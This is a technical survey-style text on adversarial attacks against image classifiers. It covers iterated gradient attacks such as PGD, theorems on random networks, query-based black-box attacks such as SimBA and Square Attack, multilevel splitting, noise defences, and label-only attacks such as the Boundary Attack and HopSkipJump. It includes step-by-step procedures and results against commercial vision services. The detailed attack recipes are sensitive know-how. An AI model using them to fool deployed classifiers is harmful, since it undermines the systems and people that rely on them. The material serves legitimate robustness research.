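On a curved loss surface, the gradient at the original picture may no longer be accurate by the end of a long step. One example is the toy loss $L(a,b) = a + 0.2b - ab$, where the original input is (0, 0) and the budget lets each value change by at most 1. The gradient there is (1, 0.2), so a full signed step goes to (1, 1), where the loss is only 0.2. The slope in $b$ is $0.2 - a$, which turns negative once $a$ passes 0.2. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time therefore reverses direction in $b$ after the first step. Six steps lead to (1, −1), where the loss is 1.8, the highest value the budget allows.

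Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended the signed step in this way and named the result the basic iterative method:

1. Start from the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, or outside the valid brightness range, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
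5. Go back to step 2, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

On the scale from 0 to 255, they used $\alpha = 1$ and took either $\epsilon + 4$ or $1.25\epsilon$ steps, whichever was smaller. For a budget of 16, this gives 20 steps. A pixel value needs 16 steps to move from its original to the edge of the budget, which leaves only four to make up for any steps in the wrong direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, runs the same loop from a random point within the budget. Its update is

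$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at $x_t$ and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, projection is the clipping in step 4 above. For an L2 budget, it shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long back to length $\epsilon$. The random start lets an attacker run the loop several times and keep the best result.

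Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test pictures to see how much the starting point matters. The final losses for each picture were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, so each picture had many different adversarial inputs of similar strength. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original picture, so an attacker who followed only that gradient would have moved away from them.

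Two other well-known attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of the highest loss within a budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, describes DeepFool as treating the boundaries around the current picture as flat and pushing the picture towards the nearest one. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of that gap's gradient. Because the real boundaries bend, the picture may not have crossed one after this step, so DeepFool repeats the estimate from the new position. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to minimize a weighted sum like the one in Szegedy and colleagues' original attack. Its versions measure the change by the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm or the number of altered values. According to *AuxBlocks* (2019), it produces small distortions but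 takes much more computation than the fast gradient sign method.

### One step compared with twenty

The effect of extra steps is clearest when the attacks being compared have the same budget and goal. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made such a comparison in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using Inception v3 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Their attacks pushed each picture towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, in either one full-budget step or several small ones. They tested an ordinary network and one they had hardened by adding one-step adversarial pictures to its training data.

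The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network still classified correctly. Both networks classified 77% to 78% of unaltered pictures correctly.

| Budget (out of 255) | Steps in the iterated attack | Ordinary network, one step | Ordinary network, iterated | Hardened network, one step | Hardened network, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 73.5% | 29.1% |
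| 4 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 74.0% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary network, one step with a budget of 2 cut the number of correct answers by more than half. Making that step eight times as long had almost no further effect, which suggests that the slopes at the original picture were no longer a good guide at that distance. The iterated attack benefited from the larger budget because it kept correcting its direction.

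Earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues with the fast gradient sign method show the same pattern over a wider range. Accuracy stayed roughly constant as the budget rose from 2 to 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where the changes made the pictures unrecognizable even to people.

Using a fixed full-length step may also understate how often a single gradient can fool a network. Sutton and colleagues varied the length of their single step and fooled ResNet50 far more often than the one-step attacks here fooled Inception v3. The networks and the exact directions differed, but part of the difference probably comes from pictures where the full step overshot and a shorter one would have fooled the network.

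Taking more gradient steps does not make up for a poorly chosen goal. On four ImageNet networks with a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 62% to 70% for the fast gradient sign method and 73% to 79% for the basic iterative method. Both methods raise the loss for the correct label. An iterated attack towards the least likely class reached 99% to 100% with the same number and size of steps as the basic iterative method.

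Against an ordinary network, a single gradient provides most of an attack's advantage over noise because it gives the direction in which to change the picture. Sutton and colleagues, for example, needed only one gradient per photograph to outdo thousands of much larger random changes. Further steps then fool the network on most of the remaining pictures.

### Hardened networks

Unlike the ordinary network, the hardened network in the table lost most of its accuracy to repeated steps rather than to the first one. One step barely reduced its accuracy, but 20 steps reduced it to 1.5%, almost as low as for the ordinary network. Its training had taught it to resist the particular perturbations that one-step attacks produce. In a related experiment with the fast gradient sign method, a network's accuracy was higher on attacked pictures (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%). Kurakin and colleagues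 think that the network had learned to recognize the pattern of the perturbation, which depends on the correct label and so reveals it.

Mądry and colleagues instead trained their networks against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after one signed step, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. One step therefore caused three quarters of the drop that 20 steps caused, and using 20 steps instead of one lowered accuracy by about 10 more percentage points.

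On MNIST, the attack's success depended on the starting point as well as the number of steps. One signed gradient step with a budget of 0.3 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. A hardened network kept 95.6% accuracy under the same attack and 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 91.8% with a single run of 100 steps and to 90.4% with 20 runs of 40 steps from different starting points. The 20 runs used eight times as many gradients as the 100-step run, so this comparison doesn't show that restarts use computation more efficiently.

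These figures date from 2016 and 2017, but PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, and its advantage over one step is greatest on hardened models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The number of steps it needs varies widely. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss levelled off within 20 steps at both budgets tested, with each step a quarter of the budget. *SDM* (2026) compared attacks on a hardened CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. In that comparison, a PGD variant called APGD stabilized only after 500 steps, split into ten separate runs of 50. With 20 steps in total, APGD had only four for each of its five runs, which helps explain why it did so badly at that setting.

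An iterated attack can also be weaker than a single step if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attributes one such result, on classifiers for cybersecurity data, to step size. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 did worse than one full signed step, and it did better only when its steps were 0.05 or longer. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, which leaves at least two thirds of the study's 0.30 budget unused.

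Steps that are too long also weaken the attack. *RAID* (2025) tested PGD on detectors of AI-generated images, using perturbations computed on other detectors. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, steps of 0.01 reduced a standard measure of the detectors' performance by 64.8%. Steps of 0.03 reduced it by 57.6%, and steps of 0.05 by 40.1%. A step longer than the budget moves a value from one side of its permitted range to the other whenever the gradient changes sign, so the attacker cannot make small corrections.

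### Networks with random weights

One-step attacks also work on networks that have never seen any data. The reason is easiest to see for a linear score whose weights are random. The weight vector $w$ then points in a random direction relative to the input $x$, so the score $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ has a typical size of only $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the slope, $\|w\|_2$, gives the distance to the boundary where the score changes sign:

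$$r \approx \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For an input with 150,528 values, this distance is about 1/388 of the input's length. Random noise would have to be about as long as the input to move it that far towards the boundary. The whole gap between noise and attack therefore exists before any training.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved a similar result for neural networks with random weights. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs, an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. They show that the output starts close to zero and that the gradient's length stays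 above a fixed value throughout the surrounding region, so following the gradient soon pushes the output past zero.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough, even when the hidden layer is far wider than the input. Suppose the input is scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$. The size of the output and the length of the gradient are then both typically around 1. For smooth units, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for each unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over the few units that an attacker needs to travel, and the gradient at the start stays approximately correct all the way to the boundary.

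They also tested the result on 100 random networks of each design, with 100 random inputs per network. Moving along the initial gradient flipped the output for every input once a network with one hidden layer had more than about 50 input units and 50 hidden units. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but they had to be larger.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, and no nearby input changes the output's sign.

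Later work has removed other restrictions. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, allow layers of any width and need the network to be nearly linear along the gradient rather than in every direction. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, cover convolutional networks, the type used in most of the image experiments above. They prove that one step succeeds with probability at least 95%, at essentially the shortest distance possible. Their proof requires smooth units, so it excludes ReLU.

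These theorems differ from the sphere theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, which starts from the geometry of the data and a given error rate. Daniely and Schacham assume nothing about how the inputs are distributed, and their result holds even when some other classifier could do the same task without adversarial inputs. A random network has adversarial inputs because of how it combines many small input values, so they can arise without flawed training data or any training at all.

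Training could make networks more or less vulnerable. A random network's outputs lie close to zero compared with how quickly they can change, but training pushes the outputs for correctly classified pictures away from zero. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that one gradient step still succeeds after "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. Most practical training moves the weights further. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent still found an adversarial input a few units away, somewhat further than the one unit estimated by $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$.

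Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against the strictest version of this idea. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the line from a picture to its one-step adversarial version crossed more of these regions than a line in a random direction. But a line can cross many regions while the gradient barely changes, so the number of crossings doesn't show how far the network is from linear. The ImageNet step counts test more directly whether the gradient stays useful. By that test, the ordinary Inception network was linear enough for one small step to fool it on most pictures, but too curved for a longer single step to do better.

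## Random proposals that are kept when they help

When an attacker proposes small random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, the proposals contain no more information about the network than ordinary noise does, so any advantage over noise has to come from keeping the successful changes and building on them.

The iterated search draws each new point near the last one that helped. Pure random search, which *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) describes, also keeps the best point found so far, but it draws every new point without regard to earlier ones, so remembering the best point doesn't guide the search.

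### What the two methods cost on a linear score

Suppose the score the attacker wants to raise is linear, so its gradient points in the same direction $n$ everywhere. Define the alignment $c$ of a perturbation as its component along $n$ divided by its length. The alignment is 1 for a step along the gradient and 0 for a step perpendicular to it. A perturbation crosses a flat boundary at distance $r$ once it is longer than $r/c$, so an attacker limited to ten times the minimal length $r$ needs an alignment of at least 0.1.

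The alignment of a random direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the flat-boundary formula. One draw reaches $c$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-c^2d/2}$, so independent sampling takes about

$$e^{c^2 d/2}$$

draws. For a photograph with 150,528 values and $c = 0.1$, this rough estimate comes to $10^{327}$, compared with about $10^{329}$ from the flat-boundary formula.

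Now let the attacker propose steps of a small length $\eta$ in random directions and keep those that raise the score. Half of all proposals do. The component of a step along $n$ has a standard deviation of $\eta/\sqrt{d}$, and the average size of a bell-curve variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, so a kept step gains $\eta\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ on average. After $k$ queries, the attacker has kept about $k/2$ steps and has moved along $n$ by

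$$\frac{k}{2}\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the $k/2$ kept steps therefore add up to a perturbation with a length of only about $\eta\sqrt{k/2}$. Dividing the progress by the length gives

$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi d}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \approx \pi c^2 d.$$

For the photograph and $c = 0.1$, this is about 4,700 queries. The number of queries grows linearly with $c^2d$ for this search, but exponentially for random sampling. The search's small gains along $n$ all have the same sign, so they add up, while the much larger sideways movements mostly cancel.

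| Alignment needed | Independent draws | Queries if helpful steps are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 19,000 | about 47 |
| 0.03 | about $10^{31}$ | about 430 |
| 0.1 | about $10^{329}$ | about 4,700 |

The difference in alignment is smaller when both methods get the same number of tries. The best of 4,700 independent draws typically has an alignment of about 0.009, roughly a tenth of what the kept steps reach. Sampling takes so long to close that gap because the alignment of the best of $N$ draws grows only with the square root of $\log N$.

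The derivation assumes that the score is exact, that the steps are short enough for the gradient to stay constant along the way, and that $c$ is small. For larger $c$, the shared drift along $n$ adds noticeably to the total length, and the number of queries needed becomes $\pi d\,c^2/(1-c^2)$. An alignment of 0.5 then takes about 158,000 queries. The attacker could measure the whole gradient with slightly fewer queries by changing one value at a time.

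On a linear score, testing every proposal on the original picture and adding up the ones that helped gives the same perturbation as updating the picture after each success, so the advantage comes from reusing results. An attacker who also weights each proposal by how much it changed the score needs only about 1,500 queries to reach an alignment of 0.1. On a curved score, updating the picture has a further benefit, because each new test then measures the slope at the current position.

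The same contrast appears when the score is bowl-shaped. *Feedback Descent* (2025) proves that if $N$ points are drawn at random from a ball around the optimum in $d$ dimensions, the average error of the best point shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/d}$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many draws, which is 32 times as many in ten dimensions and about $10^{118}$ times as many for a 784-pixel digit. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (Zhou and Spall, 2026) derives the same exponent for independent candidates with noisy scores when the loss is quadratic and has more than four dimensions.

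Iterated methods scale much better on such problems. Random Pursuit repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and moves to the best position on it. *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011) reports that on strongly convex functions, the running time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, as theory predicts. From 64 dimensions up, the number of iterations per dimension was constant.

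### Changing one pixel value at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a method close to the one in the derivation. Their attack, SimBA, picks a pixel value at random, adds 0.2 to it, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. If it doesn't fall, the attack tries subtracting 0.2 instead. It never picks the same value twice, so the steps are exactly perpendicular to one another, and $T$ kept steps together move the image a distance of $0.2\sqrt{T}$.

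On a linear score, every direction helps with one sign or the other, and finding the right sign takes 1.5 queries on average. Trying both signs therefore reduces the number of queries needed for an alignment of 0.1 from about 4,700 to about 3,500. Guo and colleagues counted between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update on real networks.

SimBA fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average perturbation length of 3.98. It also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores only for its top labels. After 5,000 queries per image, the attack removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

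The researchers also replaced single pixel values with smooth, low-frequency wave patterns. For a sample ImageNet picture, 98% of these patterns lowered the correct class's probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The average number of queries fell to 1,283 and the average length to 3.06. But the smooth patterns cannot produce every useful change. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the smooth version failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on all of them.

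### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, combined the same acceptance rule with proposals suited to image networks. Their attack lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The label changes when the margin drops below zero. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Query the model and record the margin.
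2. Choose a square at a random position. On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide.
3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and set the perturbation throughout the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Clip any value that leaves the valid brightness range.
4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than before, keep the new square, and otherwise restore what was there.
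5. Go back to step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps of a 10,000-step run. By the end, the squares are about 3 by 3 pixels. Starting with large squares brings quick gains, and shrinking them allows finer corrections later, much like reducing the step size in a gradient method.

Unlike SimBA, Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget from the first query and can overwrite an earlier change that no longer helps. With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, it fooled a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on all 1,000 ImageNet test pictures that they had classified correctly. On Inception v3 it failed on 0.3%. It averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, 31 on VGG-16 and 197 on Inception v3. Wang (2022) repeated the experiment in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient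 Improvement Analysis* and got averages of 78, 31 and 217.

These counts are far below 4,700 partly because the perturbation budget is large. Changing every value in a photograph by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 19.4, which can move the image far enough along the gradient even when the two are poorly aligned. With an alignment of 0.03, the image would move 0.58 in that direction, and the formula gives about 430 queries.

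Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured how much their choice of proposals contributes. Keeping the acceptance rule the same, they replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, drew the signs independently for every value, or started from a random pattern instead of stripes. Every version in the table fooled ResNet-50 on all the pictures.

| Shape of each change | Signs within a change | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
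|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Keeping the changes that helped was therefore enough to fool this network, even with proposals that had almost no structure. Better proposals made the attack about five times more efficient. The experiment had no version with independent draws, so it doesn't directly measure how much keeping the helpful changes contributes.

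Squares work well because the gradients of neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the gradient is constant across a square patch $h$ pixels wide, a change with the same sign at every pixel shifts the score about $h$ times as much as a change of the same size with random signs. Convolutional networks also apply small square filters to the image, and a square patch completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Both facts give information about which direction to search, but this information comes from general knowledge of image networks, not from queries to the target.

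The median number of queries for VGG-16 was 1, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures, before the attack had tried any changes to the stripes. A random perturbation can do well without using the results of earlier queries if its distribution already favours the directions to which networks are sensitive.

Other details matter less. When Wang moved the points at which the squares shrink, the average for ResNet-50 stayed between 74 and 92 queries. Changing 16 squares at once instead of one raised the average from 78 to 194. The theoretical guarantee is that, if the score is smooth, a variant with independent signs approaches a point where the slope is close to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the faster one-sign squares, because some gradients are perpendicular to all squares of a given size.

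Accepting or rejecting whole changes can work better than following gradients. Some networks have gradients that are a poor guide to nearby errors, a problem known as gradient masking. One example is an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against L-infinity attacks. With changes limited to an L2 norm of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that Square Attack may need many queries on complex images and is inefficient in targeted attacks.

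### Multilevel splitting

SimBA and Square Attack improve a single picture step by step. Multilevel splitting applies the same kind of reuse to a whole population of points. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea in 1951 in a study of particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to measure how often a network fails under random perturbations.

For a given relative accuracy, plain sampling needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the event, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Splitting avoids this by setting a series of intermediate levels. Let $s$ be the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so that the network errs when $s \geq 0$. For levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

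$$P(s \geq 0) = P(s \geq L_1)\; P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1) \cdots P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}).$$

Each factor can be moderate even if the product is tiny. Webb and colleagues choose the levels as they go:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations within the budget and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level at the value that the best tenth of the points reach, or at zero if that tenth already consists of errors.
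3. Discard the points below the level, and copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level or outside the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions of points that survived each level.

An error with a probability of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, for example, takes six levels with a survival rate of 0.1 and a seventh with a rate of 0.3. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. For a flat boundary this logarithm is about $c^2d/2$, so the number of levels is again linear in $c^2d$. The total computation grows somewhat faster, because points in higher dimensions need more random steps to spread out after copying. Webb and colleagues needed more steps per level for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

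Plain sampling and splitting were both tested on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 specified properties could be violated. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest violations, even with 10 billion draws per property. Splitting found all 172 and typically took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 properties. Both methods drew from the same distribution and queried the same network, so this tests reuse more directly than a comparison between different attacks does.

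Webb and colleagues set a probability floor of $e^{-250}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-109}$, when measuring how an MNIST network changed during training against perturbations. They counted anything rarer as zero. With 10,000 points and 1,000 random steps per level, reaching that floor takes about a billion network runs, compared with more than $10^{108}$ plain samples. An attacker could still exploit an error rarer than that.

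This method works because new trials start from earlier partial successes. No individual point has to improve steadily. A step may lower $s$ as long as the point stays above the current level, and most of the original points leave no descendants. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a similar use of splitting to estimate how often autonomous driving policies fail.

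### When there is nothing useful to keep

Reuse only helps if the score distinguishes a partial success from a failure. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10 billion combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. But if the lock reacts only to the full combination, a wrong attempt doesn't reveal whether any of the digits are correct, so the thief can only avoid repeating combinations, which halves the expected number of tries.

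A score that stays flat until the attack succeeds gives the methods above no guidance. While the score is flat, a search that keeps only strict improvements stays at its starting point, and one that also accepts ties wanders at random. In multilevel splitting, all the points tie at every level, so there is no reason to copy one instead of another. An attacker who sees only labels has this problem near the original picture but can avoid it by starting somewhere else.

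Rounding can make a smooth score flat in practice. In the example with $c = 0.1$, the attacker keeps about 2,400 steps, so each one closes only about 1/2,400 of the distance to the boundary. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, most of these steps will seem to have no effect. The effect of a larger step is easier to detect, but the gradient is more likely to change along the way.

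Noise in the score causes a similar problem. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before the network classifies it. The attacker then sometimes keeps changes that hurt the attack and discards changes that help it. The researchers prove an upper limit on the probability of such a mistake. This limit rises with the size of the noise and falls with the size of the true change in score.

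Noise added by a defender can hide the effect of a small step. Suppose the score is linear and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel value. The difference between the scores from two queries then has a standard deviation of about 0.028 times the gradient's length. SimBA changes one of 150,528 values by 0.2, which typically shifts the score by only about 0.0005 times that length. The noise is about 55 times as large as this shift, so a single comparison is hardly better than a coin toss. Changing all the values in a large square in the same direction can shift the score much more.

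The experiments are consistent with this difference. Noise of 0.02 raised SimBA's failure rate against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 28.1% to 61.2%, but raised Square Attack's only from 0% to 10.1%. It also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 74.9% to 73.0%. The attackers had tuned their methods to the defence, with the option to query each input up to ten times and average the results.

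Averaging repeated queries of the same input recovers some of the lost information, but it leaves fewer queries for the search. In a separate ImageNet test with a cap of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 35.3% of pictures without averaging, 20.0% with five queries per input and 17.1% with ten. An attack that estimates gradients from random probes did slightly worse with averaging, probably because it had fewer queries left for steps.

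Zhou and Spall point out that noisy comparisons also favour candidates with lucky measurements, which then set too high a standard for later candidates. They propose averaging more measurements as the search goes on and requiring a minimum improvement that gradually shrinks to zero. The search then converges to the best point, but testing 1,000 candidates takes about half a million measurements.

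Even an informative comparison may help little if each proposal is a large jump. *Feedback Descent* tested a language model that proposed drug-like molecules, each given a computed score for how well it binds to a protein and resembles a drug. When the model learned only whether its latest molecule was better than the previous candidate, its average score over six proteins was 8.17. Keeping the best of a set of independent proposals gave an average of 8.13. The iterated version did better on three proteins and worse on the other three. When the model also received written explanations of why one molecule beat another, the average rose to 9.91. Keeping helpful steps is supposed to work because many small gains add up, but a newly written molecule may not preserve what was good about the last one.

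## Attacks that see only the final label

SimBA and Square Attack need numerical scores, so they fail against a service that returns only the winning label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) shows that the attacker's loss becomes a step function, flat almost everywhere with a jump at the decision boundary. Estimating its slope from small changes in each pixel value therefore gives zero.

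A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker the most information when both answers are equally likely. Near the original picture, the attacker can predict the answer, so the query is wasted. At a point on the boundary, about half of small random steps change the label, and each answer shows which side the step ended on.

Label-only attacks start with a large change that already produces a wrong label, then shrink it while keeping the label wrong. The attacker can measure the size of the change without querying the model, and that size provides the graded signal that the labels lack.

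Finding a starting point is usually easy. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random until the network changes its label. Noise works here because it replaces the picture completely. For a targeted attack, they start from a photograph of the target class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the same two stages, finding a successful change and then shrinking it, as typical of attacks that rely only on queries.

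### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack shrinks the change by a random walk along the boundary. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for each pixel value, and scale the result to a small fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original picture.
2. Add this to the current picture, then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. The picture has now moved sideways.
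3. Query the model. If the original label has come back, discard the move.
4. Otherwise, move a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance towards the original and query again. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong, and return to the previous one if not.

A sideways move can take the picture deeper into the region of wrong labels, so the attack can then move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. This stops working when the perturbation meets a flat boundary at a right angle. The current picture is then the point on the boundary closest to the original, and every sideways move that keeps the same distance from the original leads back to the correct label.

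The attack tunes both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, the picture should keep the wrong label after about half of these steps. The attack shortens $\delta$ when the rate is much lower, because the steps are then too long, and lengthens it when the rate is close to 50% or higher. It adjusts $\epsilon$ similarly, based on how often the inward moves succeed. As the picture approaches the closest point, $\epsilon$ has to shrink towards zero, and the attack stops.

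Brendel and colleagues compared the result with three gradient attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures. They squared the change to each pixel value, averaged over the picture and took the median over all pictures. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, with the equivalent L2 length for pixel values between 0 and 1. They counted passes through the network for three of the attacks, using 20 pictures.

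| Attack | Median squared change per value | Equivalent L2 length | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 | not counted | not counted |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 | about 7 | about 37 |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack found changes to the input whose length was within about 15% of DeepFool's. It also beat the Carlini-Wagner attack here, but the ranking varied between datasets, and Carlini-Wagner found the smallest changes on MNIST. In targeted attacks, Carlini-Wagner did better than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested.

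Most of the 1.2 million passes went into making a tiny change even smaller. The final changes average less than a tenth of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps, so saving the picture in a common image format would erase most of them. In a targeted example, a picture that the network labelled "Dalmatian" already looked like an ordinary cat after about 10,000 queries.

The Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's gradients almost vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on them, with perturbations longer than on the undistilled networks by about 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10.

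Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which identify brands and celebrities, using only the top name in each response. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Some of the altered pictures contained slightly visible noise, but most were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards its failed proposals, although a failure shows which way not to go. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the direction that leads most steeply into the region of wrong labels. Their attack repeats three operations:

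1. **Find the boundary.** Query the midpoint between the current wrongly labelled picture and the original, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. For a photograph with 150,528 values, about 26 halvings reach the required precision.
2. **Estimate a direction.** Send a batch of slightly altered copies of the boundary point to the model, and combine the answers.
3. **Take a step.** Move in the estimated direction, starting with a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. Halve the step until the label is wrong, then return to the first operation.

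For the second operation, let $x_t$ be the boundary point and $u_1, \dots, u_B$ random directions of length one. Let $\phi$ be +1 if the attack still succeeds at a given point and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

The formula adds the directions that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that lost it, so their components along the gradient add up. In practice, the attack first subtracts the batch's mean $\phi$ from each $\phi$, which reduces the error when the point lies slightly off the boundary.

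The probes have to be very short, because longer probes give a biased estimate when the boundary is curved. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches the true gradient direction as the probe length $\delta$ shrinks to zero. They set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$, the number of pixel values.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, work out how accurate such an estimate is. If the probes are centred exactly on the boundary and the answers are reliable, $n$ queries give an average alignment with the gradient of about

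$$C \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi(d-1)}{2n}}} .$$

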